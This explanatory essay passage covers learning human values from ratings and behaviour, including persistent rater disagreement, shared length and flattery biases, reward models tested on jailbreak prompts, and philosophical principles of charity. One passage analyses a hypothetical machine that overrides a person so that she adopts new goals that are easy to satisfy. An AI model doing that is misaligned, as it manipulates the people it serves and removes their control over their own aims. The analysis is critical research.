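A developer can instead collect several comparisons from each person. Earlier proofs that mixtures of preferences can be recovered often relied on such data, as *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) notes.

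Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show what repetition adds. They measure *persistent disagreement*, τ, by how much raters differ in their average answer to a question. If a rater's repeated answers are independent apart from her stable tendencies, then

τ = 2 × (how often two raters disagree − how often one rater disagrees with herself)

Suppose that 70 percent of choices favour a short answer over a long one. The table applies the formula to three possible explanations.

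| Explanation | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with herself | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater picks the short answer 70% of the time | 42% | 42% | 0 |
| 70% always pick the short answer, 30% always the long one | 42% | 0% | 0.84 |
| 40% always pick the short answer, 60% don't care and toss a coin | 42% | 30% | 0.24 |

One anonymous choice per rater is not enough to tell these explanations apart, but asking each rater twice is. Even then, we could not conclude that 60 percent of raters don't care, since other mixtures also give a τ of 0.24. Establishing that requires letting raters decline to choose.

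Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a rule for developers. Under the rule, developers ask more questions or abstain if many raters have no preference, personalise if raters disagree persistently, and otherwise treat the disagreement as noise. In simulations, the rule worked with at most 64 repeated pairs and 64 chances to abstain per question, together with 512 ordinary comparisons. But for the same cases, the guarantee they prove would require about 9,000 repeated pairs to be 95 percent sure about a single question. In practice, raters who remember their first answer will repeat it, which makes disagreement look more persistent than it is.

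Aiyer and Shao use repeated comparisons to recover average values. If a user picks A in W of d comparisons with B, and β is 1, one of their methods estimates the difference in value as

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

where a sum with no terms is zero. When the true difference is 1, this estimate averages 0.46 with one comparison, 0.93 with five and 0.99 with ten. Each user's estimate is noisy, but the noise averages out over many users, and the remaining error shrinks exponentially with d. Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of comparisons needed per person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two chatbots' average values, and that no method can do better. A more obvious method, which forces each estimate into the possible range before averaging, needs a number that grows with 1/Δ².

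These results depend on knowing β and on everyone having the same β. If a user cares a great deal but reads carelessly, her interests will count for too little in the average.

### Personalised reward models

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that ordinary RLHF averages over differences between users and so serves some groups poorly. They instead learn a reward function for each user by inferring a hidden variable from the user's comparisons and making the reward model depend on it. PEMIRL similarly infers a hidden context for each task, but from demonstrations.

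How much personalisation helps depends on how much users differ. Chidambaram and colleagues also used opinion polls to simulate users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. Their method predicted 73.5 percent of choices, averaged over the four countries, compared with 73.0 percent for one model trained on everyone. Even models trained with each user's country known reached only 74.0 percent. The gain was small, as it was for Cai and colleagues' 1,287 real users.

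The benefit was larger when one chatbot had to serve all four groups. A group's regret is how much worse the chatbot does for that group than a model trained for it. Training the chatbot to minimise the largest regret of any group gave a largest regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training and 3.54 for picking one of the specialised models at random.

All these methods treat a stable difference between users as a difference in what they want, but some stable differences are probably errors. For example, one rater may always pick the answer with more references because she never checks them, while another may check. A model personalised to the first rater will keep giving her unreliable references. Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that persistent disagreement may not reflect a difference in values that developers should respect.

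### A bias that every rater shares

Now suppose that every rater overvalues long answers. Each extra paragraph adds b units to a response's appeal without making it any better, so rater h chooses according to

rₕ(response) + b × (number of paragraphs)

The comparisons reveal only the sum of what the raters value and their shared bias b, just as the students' deadlines revealed only the sum of their goals and their common delay. Pooled training therefore includes b in the common reward function, and personalised training includes it in each rater's. Repeated comparisons and choices among three responses measure the sum more precisely but don't separate its parts. If all raters give a little extra credit to responses that flatter them, the learned rewards will include that extra credit too.

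Methods that look for disagreement between raters miss such a bias because all the raters share it. Suppose two answers are equally good and every rater picks the longer one 70 percent of the time. Then τ is 0, and the rule Saravanan and colleagues propose would treat the other 30 percent of choices as noise, which amounts to deciding that the longer answer is better.

The Dawid–Skene model does even worse, because it assumes that raters make independent errors. Suppose that three raters look only at length and pick the longer answer 90 percent of the time, and that the longer answer is correct on 60 percent of questions. Each rater is right 58 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1), but any two of them agree on 82 percent of questions, so the model estimates that each is right 90 percent of the time. If a fourth rater joins who is always right, she will agree with each of the others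 on only 58 percent of questions, and the model will estimate her accuracy at 60 percent. A developer who screened raters by agreement would therefore drop the only good rater. The model fits all four raters' answers perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal the problem.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured some effects of raters all leaving something out. They used comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training chatbots. In half of these, raters had picked the more helpful and honest response, and in the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score, and used them to calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses themselves explain. The rest is due to hidden context. They also trained ordinary reward models and tested them on *jailbreaks*, requests designed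 to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

| Comparisons used for training | r² | How often the ordinary model prefers the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.53 | 25.1% |

The model trained on the comparisons with the least sign of hidden context rewarded harmful responses most often. These raters were following instructions, so this result does not measure a psychological bias such as a weakness for flattery. But the effect on the data is similar, because a consideration that every rater ignores does not show up as disagreement.

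Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on both kinds of comparison and made use of the disagreement between raters. They judged each response by the bottom 1 percent of its score distribution, so a response did badly if either kind of rater might object to it. With the better version of their method, the share of harmful responses preferred fell from 25.1 to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. This worked because some raters had objected to harmful responses, so it would not help against padding if no rater minded padding.

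A developer can measure how much length influences raters by showing them the same answer with and without padding. If raters pick the padded version 60 percent of the time, padding is worth 0.4 units on the Bradley–Terry scale. The developer could then subtract 0.4 units from the score of padded answers, but the experiment does not show that they should, since some readers may find a slower explanation easier to follow. Similarly, an experiment with added compliments would show that raters respond to praise, but not that the scores should be corrected for it, since a rater might say she enjoys it.

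Testing the corrected reward model on new comparisons from the same raters would not show whether the correction was right either. On pairs that differ only in padding, the uncorrected model predicts 60 percent of choices correctly, while the corrected model can do no better than 50 percent. So if the raters' preference for padding is a mistake, the better reward function gets the lower score.

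## Assumptions that separate goals from mistakes, and where they can come from

Raters' choices cannot settle whether a taste for padding is a mistake, but most people would have an opinion on it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines. People who can tell a friend's goals from her mistakes must therefore rely on assumptions they did not get by observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and think that finding a minimal set of them would be an ideal way to continue their work.

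An assumption that separates goals from mistakes is useful if it rules out the relabellings that would mislead an assistant, such as reversing every goal or swapping the wish to smoke with the wish to quit. Researchers often assume that people are roughly competent. They may start from an optimal planner, assume limits on losses, or assume that raters do better than chance. Philosophers have examined a more general form of this assumption.

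### The principle of charity

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asks how the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what he believes, wants and means. An imaginary interpreter knows all of those facts, including the state of every particle in Karl's body and what Karl would do under other conditions. To infer Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from these facts, the interpreter relies on a common-sense theory of how people work.

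Two of Lewis's principles directly concern goals. Under the *Rationalization Principle*, the interpreter looks for beliefs and desires that give Karl good reasons for what he does. Under the *Principle of Charity*, the interpreter attributes to Karl the beliefs and desires that the interpreter thinks he ought to have. Karl's desires can still differ from the interpreter's. Lewis suggests looking for a common set of basic values that would produce roughly the interpreter's desires when combined with the interpreter's beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with Karl's beliefs. He also allows for differences in upbringing, such as whether Karl learned to like raw eel.

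The Rationalization Principle limits the planner. It counts against the anti-greedy account of the smoker, on which she does the opposite of what she wants, but not against the greedy account, on which she wants to do exactly what she does and so has a good reason for all of it. Charity limits the reward function. It counts against the greedy account because few interpreters would value, for its own sake, smoking when one has a craving and refraining when one doesn't.

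Elliott (*Radical Misinterpretation*, 2023) explains that Lewis later expected behaviour and its causes to leave people's desires badly underdetermined, even if an interpreter assumes that people are mostly rational. Lewis therefore also limited what a person can intelligibly want. For example, he ruled out a basic craving for a saucer of mud. According to Elliott, Lewis required people only to make sense more often than not, never to be perfectly rational.

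The two principles conflict in the smoker's case. The wish to smoke explains her evenings better, but the wish to quit is closer to what most interpreters would want in her place. Lewis expected such conflicts. He accepted that several compromises might be equally good when no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, and gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations could both be perfect. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he wrote, the proof would show only that some principles were still missing. Lewis could have read Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem this way, but that reading would not identify the missing principles.

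Donald Davidson, whose work Lewis was responding to, was less troubled than Lewis by rival interpretations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue". She may use "blue" to mean green, or she may use it as we do and have a false belief about emeralds. Davidson held that nothing in the world settles which reading is correct, and compared the choice to one between Fahrenheit and Celsius. Piers Rawling notes that, for Davidson, perhaps infinitely many interpretations satisfy the principle of charity and fit the behaviour.

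The comparison with temperature works for harmless ambiguities, such as the zero point of a reward function, but not for the smoker. An assistant that mixed up the two readings of her behaviour would bring cigarettes to someone who wanted to quit.

### Whose values the interpreter uses

Charity gets its content from the interpreter's own values, which Davidson argues is unavoidable in *The Interpersonal Comparison of Values* (2004). The economist John Harsanyi had argued that if two people behave alike in every relevant respect, we have no scientific reason to suppose that one wants things more strongly. Davidson replies that we have no scientific reason to suppose that their desires are equally strong either. If one labourer accepts lower wages than another, we can rescale either man's utilities without changing any prediction about which jobs he will take. Davidson concludes that we already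 compare people when we attribute desires to them, because we use our own desires as a standard.

An observer who follows this advice will do well with people who resemble the observer. Lillehammer, in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, concludes that the argument can guarantee agreement on only a limited range of comparatively basic values. Davidson himself placed fairness, justice and social welfare far from the values we must share to understand each other at all. An assistant that relies on charity may therefore be able to infer that its user wants to avoid pain, but not how she would divide an inheritance.

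Charity must also allow for weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes Davidson's suggestion that a mind has loosely separate parts, each mostly rational, and that a desire in one part can cause a desire in another without being a reason for it. On this view, the smoker's craving and her resolution could belong to different parts, and an assistant would still have to decide which part to serve.

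Armstrong and Mindermann consider basing the assumption of competence on biology instead, since apparent biases may be the best that a brain with limited computing power could do in the environments where people evolved. They object that this assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which is certainly false. For example, a couple who use contraception are not making a mistake about how to have more children.

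### Interpreting a whole community

Lewis came to think he had been wrong to interpret Karl in isolation. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. Suppose a certain electrical state normally stores a particular number in register 17, but has different effects in one defective calculator. We would still say that the number is in register 17, because the state stores it there in other calculators of the same model. Similarly, Karl might want fame even if nothing he does suggests it, because he is in a state that amounts to a desire for fame in most people.

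This resembles the shared-planner assumption, except that the interpreter can also see people's inner states. The interpreter could then find that Carla, who usually takes fruit, wants cake. She might be in the state that leads most people to take cake, but take fruit because of something unusual about her.

However, the result depends on which group we compare the smoker with, and Lewis acknowledges that this can be unclear. Her craving may resemble a state that is an ordinary desire in most people but a compulsion in most people with an addiction. Lewis also says that exceptions cannot be too common. This condition fits a single faulty calculator better than a weakness that millions of smokers share. If every calculator had the same fault, comparing them would not reveal it.

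Observing a larger community helps if the observer already knows something reliable about its values. Suppose each person in a town has a 60 percent chance of preferring cake to fruit. The observer knows this, but thinks it equally likely that everyone chooses what they prefer and that everyone chooses the opposite. If 6 of the first 10 people take cake, it becomes 2.25 times as likely that people choose what they prefer as that they choose the opposite. If 60 of 100 do, the ratio is about 3,300, and if 600 of 1,000 do, it is about 10³⁵. In a large community, a slight known tendency in people's tastes is therefore enough to rule out a reversal that affects everyone, even though it is weak evidence about any one person.

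But suppose the observer is only 90 percent sure that 60 percent of people prefer cake, and thinks that otherwise only 40 percent do. Two explanations then fit the thousand choices equally well. Either 60 percent prefer cake and people choose what they prefer, or 40 percent prefer cake and people choose the opposite. The probability of the first explanation levels off at 90 percent as the town grows. So a larger population can help the observer use knowledge of what people value to learn how they choose, but it cannot make that knowledge more certain.

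### People's judgements of one another

A learner could try to infer a normative assumption from people's verdicts on each other, instead of being given one. For the two-state smoker, two verdicts are enough to single out one of the five decompositions. If a judge says that she makes a mistake when she smokes with a craving, but not when she refrains without one, then she must have a weak will and want to quit. If we count only immediate rewards, 9 of the 81 possible reward functions remain, and never smoking is the best policy under all 9.

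Armstrong and Mindermann observe that such judgements often agree. They conclude that the judges must share assumptions, since behaviour alone cannot support the judgements. This explains the agreement convincingly, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. The judges may agree because they resemble one another. Davidson remarks that the easiest errors to allow for in others are those we might have made in their place. A judge who has tried to give up chocolate can imagine what the smoker is going through, and will probably reach the same verdict as other judges who have tried to give something up.

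The agreement is also far from complete. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. She attributed this to different cultural conceptions of the person rather than to differences in what people knew or could understand. A learner trained on one group's judgements would learn that group's way of attributing behaviour to goals or circumstances.

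People from the same culture can also disagree about what is rational. In the *Allais paradox*, many people choose a certain million dollars over a gamble with a small chance of five million and a tiny chance of nothing. When both options will probably pay nothing, they choose the one with the larger prize. These two choices together are inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after reading arguments for one of the answers. A learner that used their original judgments would therefore acquire a different planner from one that used their revised judgments.

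With more judges, a learner could predict the typical verdict more accurately and discount the verdicts of eccentric judges. More judges would not help with an error that they all share, just as extra raters did not help when all of them paid attention to length. People also tend to miss their own biases, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, so judges may fail to recognise a mistake because they make it themselves.

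A verdict on someone's behaviour is also behaviour, and may express what the judge wants. For example, a neighbour who dislikes smoke in the stairwell has a motive for saying that a smoker would be happier if she quit. Agreement between people with opposing interests, such as the neighbour and the smoker's tobacconist, would be more informative. It could rule out self-interest as the explanation, but not a belief that both absorbed from the same culture.

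### What people say they want

The smoker is better placed than her neighbour to know what she wants, and she says that she wants to quit. To use her statement as evidence, an observer has to assume that she tends to tell the truth about her wishes and that her words mean what the observer thinks they mean.

Lewis bases meaning on what he calls a convention of truthfulness. In his example, Karl's word for a lion is "Ionlay". Karl wants to shout it only when a lion is present, believes that his companions want the same, and expects a lion when he hears them shout it. One person alone cannot have a convention, so a community's speech can provide evidence that no individual's could.

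What people say is evidence against some relabellings but not others. Suppose we swap the wish to smoke and the wish to quit in everyone, and leave all other wishes unchanged. The many smokers who say "I want to quit" would then be saying something false, although they use "want" truthfully when they ask for salt. We would have to suppose that they all lie about this one subject, or that "want" has a special meaning there. But if we reverse every wish, and take "want" to mean what we call "dread", everything people say remains true. A woman who says "I want the salt" would dread it, and take it because she always chooses what she dreads. We therefore need a principle like charity, in addition to the evidence of speech, to exclude a complete reversal, though charity alone does poorly with the smoking case.

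The assumption of truthfulness is also weaker for wishes than for facts. Lewis holds that the beliefs people express should normally be the ones they have, unless they have a reason for deception or secrecy. He thought there should be a corresponding principle for desires, but did not quite see how to state it. Davidson similarly argues that someone who makes a sincere assertion nearly always believes it. But a smoker who sincerely says she wants to quit may well believe it and still be wrong.

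How much this matters depends on how often people misreport their wishes. According to the CDC, 67.7 percent of American smokers said in a survey that they wanted to quit. Suppose 90 percent of those who really want to quit say so. If 10 percent of the others also say so, perhaps out of embarrassment, then 72 percent of smokers want to quit. If half of the others say so, the figure falls to 44 percent, and if 60 percent do, to 26 percent. A larger survey would measure the 67.7 percent more precisely but would not show which of these figures is right. Asking the same people again would not help much, because someone who is embarrassed today will probably be embarrassed next week.

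Even trivial changes to an interview can affect the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig (1983), in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

An observer could give more weight to what people regret, or to what they endorse after reflection. Regret is evidence of a mistake only if the person judges better when she regrets the act than when she did it. The smoker regrets her cigarette in the morning, but on some evenings she may also regret throwing away a full packet. Reflection seems more impartial, but someone must decide how long she should reflect, with what information and with whom, and Armstrong and Mindermann consider the philosophical proposals for this underdefined and disputed.

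An assistant that relies on later endorsement may also try to produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a machine that can either leave a person alone or override her behaviour so that she acts on new goals. Suppose that leaving her alone is worth 10 units by her original goals. Overriding her is worth 9 by those goals and 200 by the new ones, which the machine has chosen because they are easy to satisfy. If the machine gives a probability of only 1 percent to the idea that the new goals are truly hers, overriding her has an expected value of

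0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91

The machine therefore overrides her. Her later contentment would be poor evidence that it had done the right thing.

### Looking inside the agent

The process that produces an agent's behaviour and speech might reveal what the agent wants, even if the behaviour and speech alone do not. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and only one of the 990 hands Bob could have would beat it, but he is playing very confidently. She calls, so they will compare hands. She may want to win the money and have judged her chances by the cards. Or she may hope to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged her chances by his confidence. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and both explain the call.

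Now suppose Alice is a program whose code we can read. One version estimates P_win, her probability of winning, from the cards, and calls if this estimate is above 0.5. The other version estimates P_win from Bob's behaviour and calls if this estimate is *below* 0.5. Anyone reading the code would say the first version wants money and the second wants Bob.

As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, this depends on the variables meaning what their names suggest. If we rename P_win as P_lose in the second program, it estimates Alice's probability of losing from Bob's behaviour and calls if that probability is low. This would be sensible for someone who wants money and thinks Bob's confidence is a bluff. The rest of the code is unchanged, and neurons have no names that would distinguish the two interpretations.

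An observer could try to infer what a variable means from what affects it. Elliott quotes such a principle from Lewis, that a state typically caused by round things before the eyes is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. If confident opponents usually hold strong cards, a variable that falls when Bob is confident more plausibly represents Alice's probability of winning. But this inference assumes that Alice's estimates are usually right, which applies the assumption of competence to beliefs instead of choices.

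Studying many agents can make this assumption more reliable. If thousands of players had the same variable, and it rose with their actual chances of winning in nearly all of them, we would have good reason to interpret it as representing the chances of winning in Alice too, as Lewis does with the defective calculator. A weakness common to all players would still be hard to recognise.

The internal facts could also include feelings. In *Affect, desire and interpretation*, Williams adds how good or bad experiences feel to the facts that a correct interpretation must fit, to explain how we can compare the strength of different people's desires. This might prevent an observer from reversing all of the smoker's goals at once, since pain would still feel bad. It would not settle whether she wants to quit, because the cigarette can feel good whether or not she does.

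### Measuring how well an agent pursues a goal

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed inferring goals through a measure of intelligence. An agent pursues a goal intelligently, by this measure, if few randomly chosen policies would achieve it as well. In simplified form, a candidate goal U gets the score

2^(−K(U)) / P(a random policy does at least as well by U)

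where K(U) is the goal's Kolmogorov complexity. The score favours goals that are simple and that the agent achieves unusually well.

Suppose the smoker smokes on nine evenings out of ten, and under a random policy each evening is a coin toss. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns contain at least nine evenings of smoking, so dividing by the probability of such a pattern multiplies the score of the wish to smoke by 93. The wish to quit gets a factor of about 1, because nearly every pattern contains no more smoking than hers. A reward function of zero also gets a factor of 1, because all policies do equally well under it.

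The greedy reward function, which rewards her for doing exactly what she did, gets a factor of 1,024. But its description has to specify the evening on which she refrained, which takes at least 3.3 more bits and reduces the factor to 102. One more bit would halve this to 51, less than the factor for the wish to smoke.

This improves on simplicity alone, which could not distinguish a goal from its negative. If she smokes on 88 evenings out of 100, the factor for the wish to smoke rises to about 10¹⁵, while the factors for zero reward and for the wish to quit stay near 1. The greedy reward function is harder to rule out, because the penalty for listing her exceptions grows almost exactly as fast as its factor. Its disadvantage therefore stays at roughly the fixed penalty for the extra instructions.

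The measure counts success as evidence of a goal, which excludes reversal. So the more evenings the observer sees, with nothing else in the record, the more certain it becomes that the smoker wants to smoke. Adding other smokers has the same effect. Knowing what she would do in other situations could help. If she would throw away packets and refuse to order cigarettes in advance, the wish to quit would explain actions that few random policies would take. Whether this evidence outweighs her evenings depends on how many situations of each kind the observer includes and how the random policies are chosen.

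### Inferring values from other values

If the smoker takes care of her health in most other respects, that also seems to be evidence that she would rather not smoke. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes a general method based on inferring what people want from their other goals. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a cousin of Emmanuel Macron whom he has never met doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten health and safety, which the cousin presumably values.

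De Font-Reaulx divides the value of an outcome o into its intrinsic value r(o) and its expected effect on other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ [expected value from xᵢ if o happens − expected value from xᵢ if o does not happen]

Suppose Miriam thinks that a vaccination would reduce her risk of flu from 10 to 4 percent, and having flu is worth −50 to her. If the injection has no intrinsic value, being vaccinated is worth −50 × 0.04 − (−50 × 0.10) = 3 units. An observer who knows how she feels about flu can therefore predict that she will want the vaccine. An observer can also infer her dislike of flu from her decision to be vaccinated.

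De Font-Reaulx criticises IRL for missing these connections. A standard method might conclude from Miriam's behaviour that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and would then have no basis for predicting what else she would do to avoid flu. He also doubts that data from other people can fill the gap in general. Spotify can predict that a listener will like an unfamiliar band because many others have similar tastes, but there are no data on people's choices about a catastrophe that has never happened. People can still predict that others would want to avoid it, because it would destroy much else that they value.

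This lets the observer use one reliable fact about a person's values to learn about many others. That was missing in the earlier example, where the sandwich was evidence against a complete reversal of the person's values, but the wishes to smoke and to quit could still be exchanged. A population could strengthen the method by showing which basic values and beliefs are common. However, the method still doesn't determine the sign, because if we change the sign of every intrinsic value, the formula changes the sign of every other value too, and all the connections between them still hold.

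The intrinsic values can also make evidence about a person's other concerns inconclusive. Suppose the smoker's concern for her health contributes −10 to the value of a cigarette. If the pleasure of smoking has an intrinsic value of 4, the cigarette is worth −6 overall and she wants to quit. If it has an intrinsic value of 12, the cigarette is worth 2 and she wants to smoke. An observer who knows how much she values her health, but not how much weight to give the pleasure, can't tell whether she wants to quit.

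The method also assumes that people connect their values rationally. De Font-Reaulx supports this with neuroscience research, which he takes to show that the brain computes expected values much as his formula does. The smoker may be a case where this computation goes wrong. If so, the formula describes what she would want if she were consistent, and an assistant would need a further assumption to treat that as what she does want. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether a machine should help someone to smoke if she smokes only because she falsely believes that it has negligible effects on her health.

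### What language models may have absorbed

Language models learn from novels, advice columns, diaries and arguments, in which people often attribute goals and mistakes to each other. To predict such writing, a model has to learn when writers describe a smoker as wanting to quit but failing, and when they describe her as enjoying a cigarette. It could therefore acquire people's normative assumptions without anyone having to state them explicitly.

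The experiments with simulated users give some indirect evidence for this. Language models supplied the simulated users' preferences in Singh and colleagues' experiments and their goals in Suh and colleagues' experiments, and real people liked the best of the resulting chatbots. The models must therefore contain some information about what people want, at least from travel tips and recipes. But Suh and colleagues saw a clear benefit only when the simulated users also imitated how real people type, so these models may be better at describing what a person wants than at reproducing how the person tries to get it.

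Neither project tested a case like the smoker's. A more direct test would be to describe people's behaviour to a model and compare its verdicts with those of human judges from several cultures. Close agreement would show that the model had learned how those judges separate goals from mistakes, but not that the judges were right or that the model would use their assumptions when it acted. For example, a model might write perceptively about addiction and still add cigarettes to the smoker's shopping because she had bought them every week.

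Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to writing, because writing is a form of human behaviour. A model that predicts text perfectly can reproduce what authors would say about the smoker, but developers who treat those statements as true are assuming that authors are truthful and competent judges of other people. More text improves the predictions but does not test that assumption. A model trained only on text from a time when people considered smoking a harmless pleasure would probably infer that the smoker wants to smoke.
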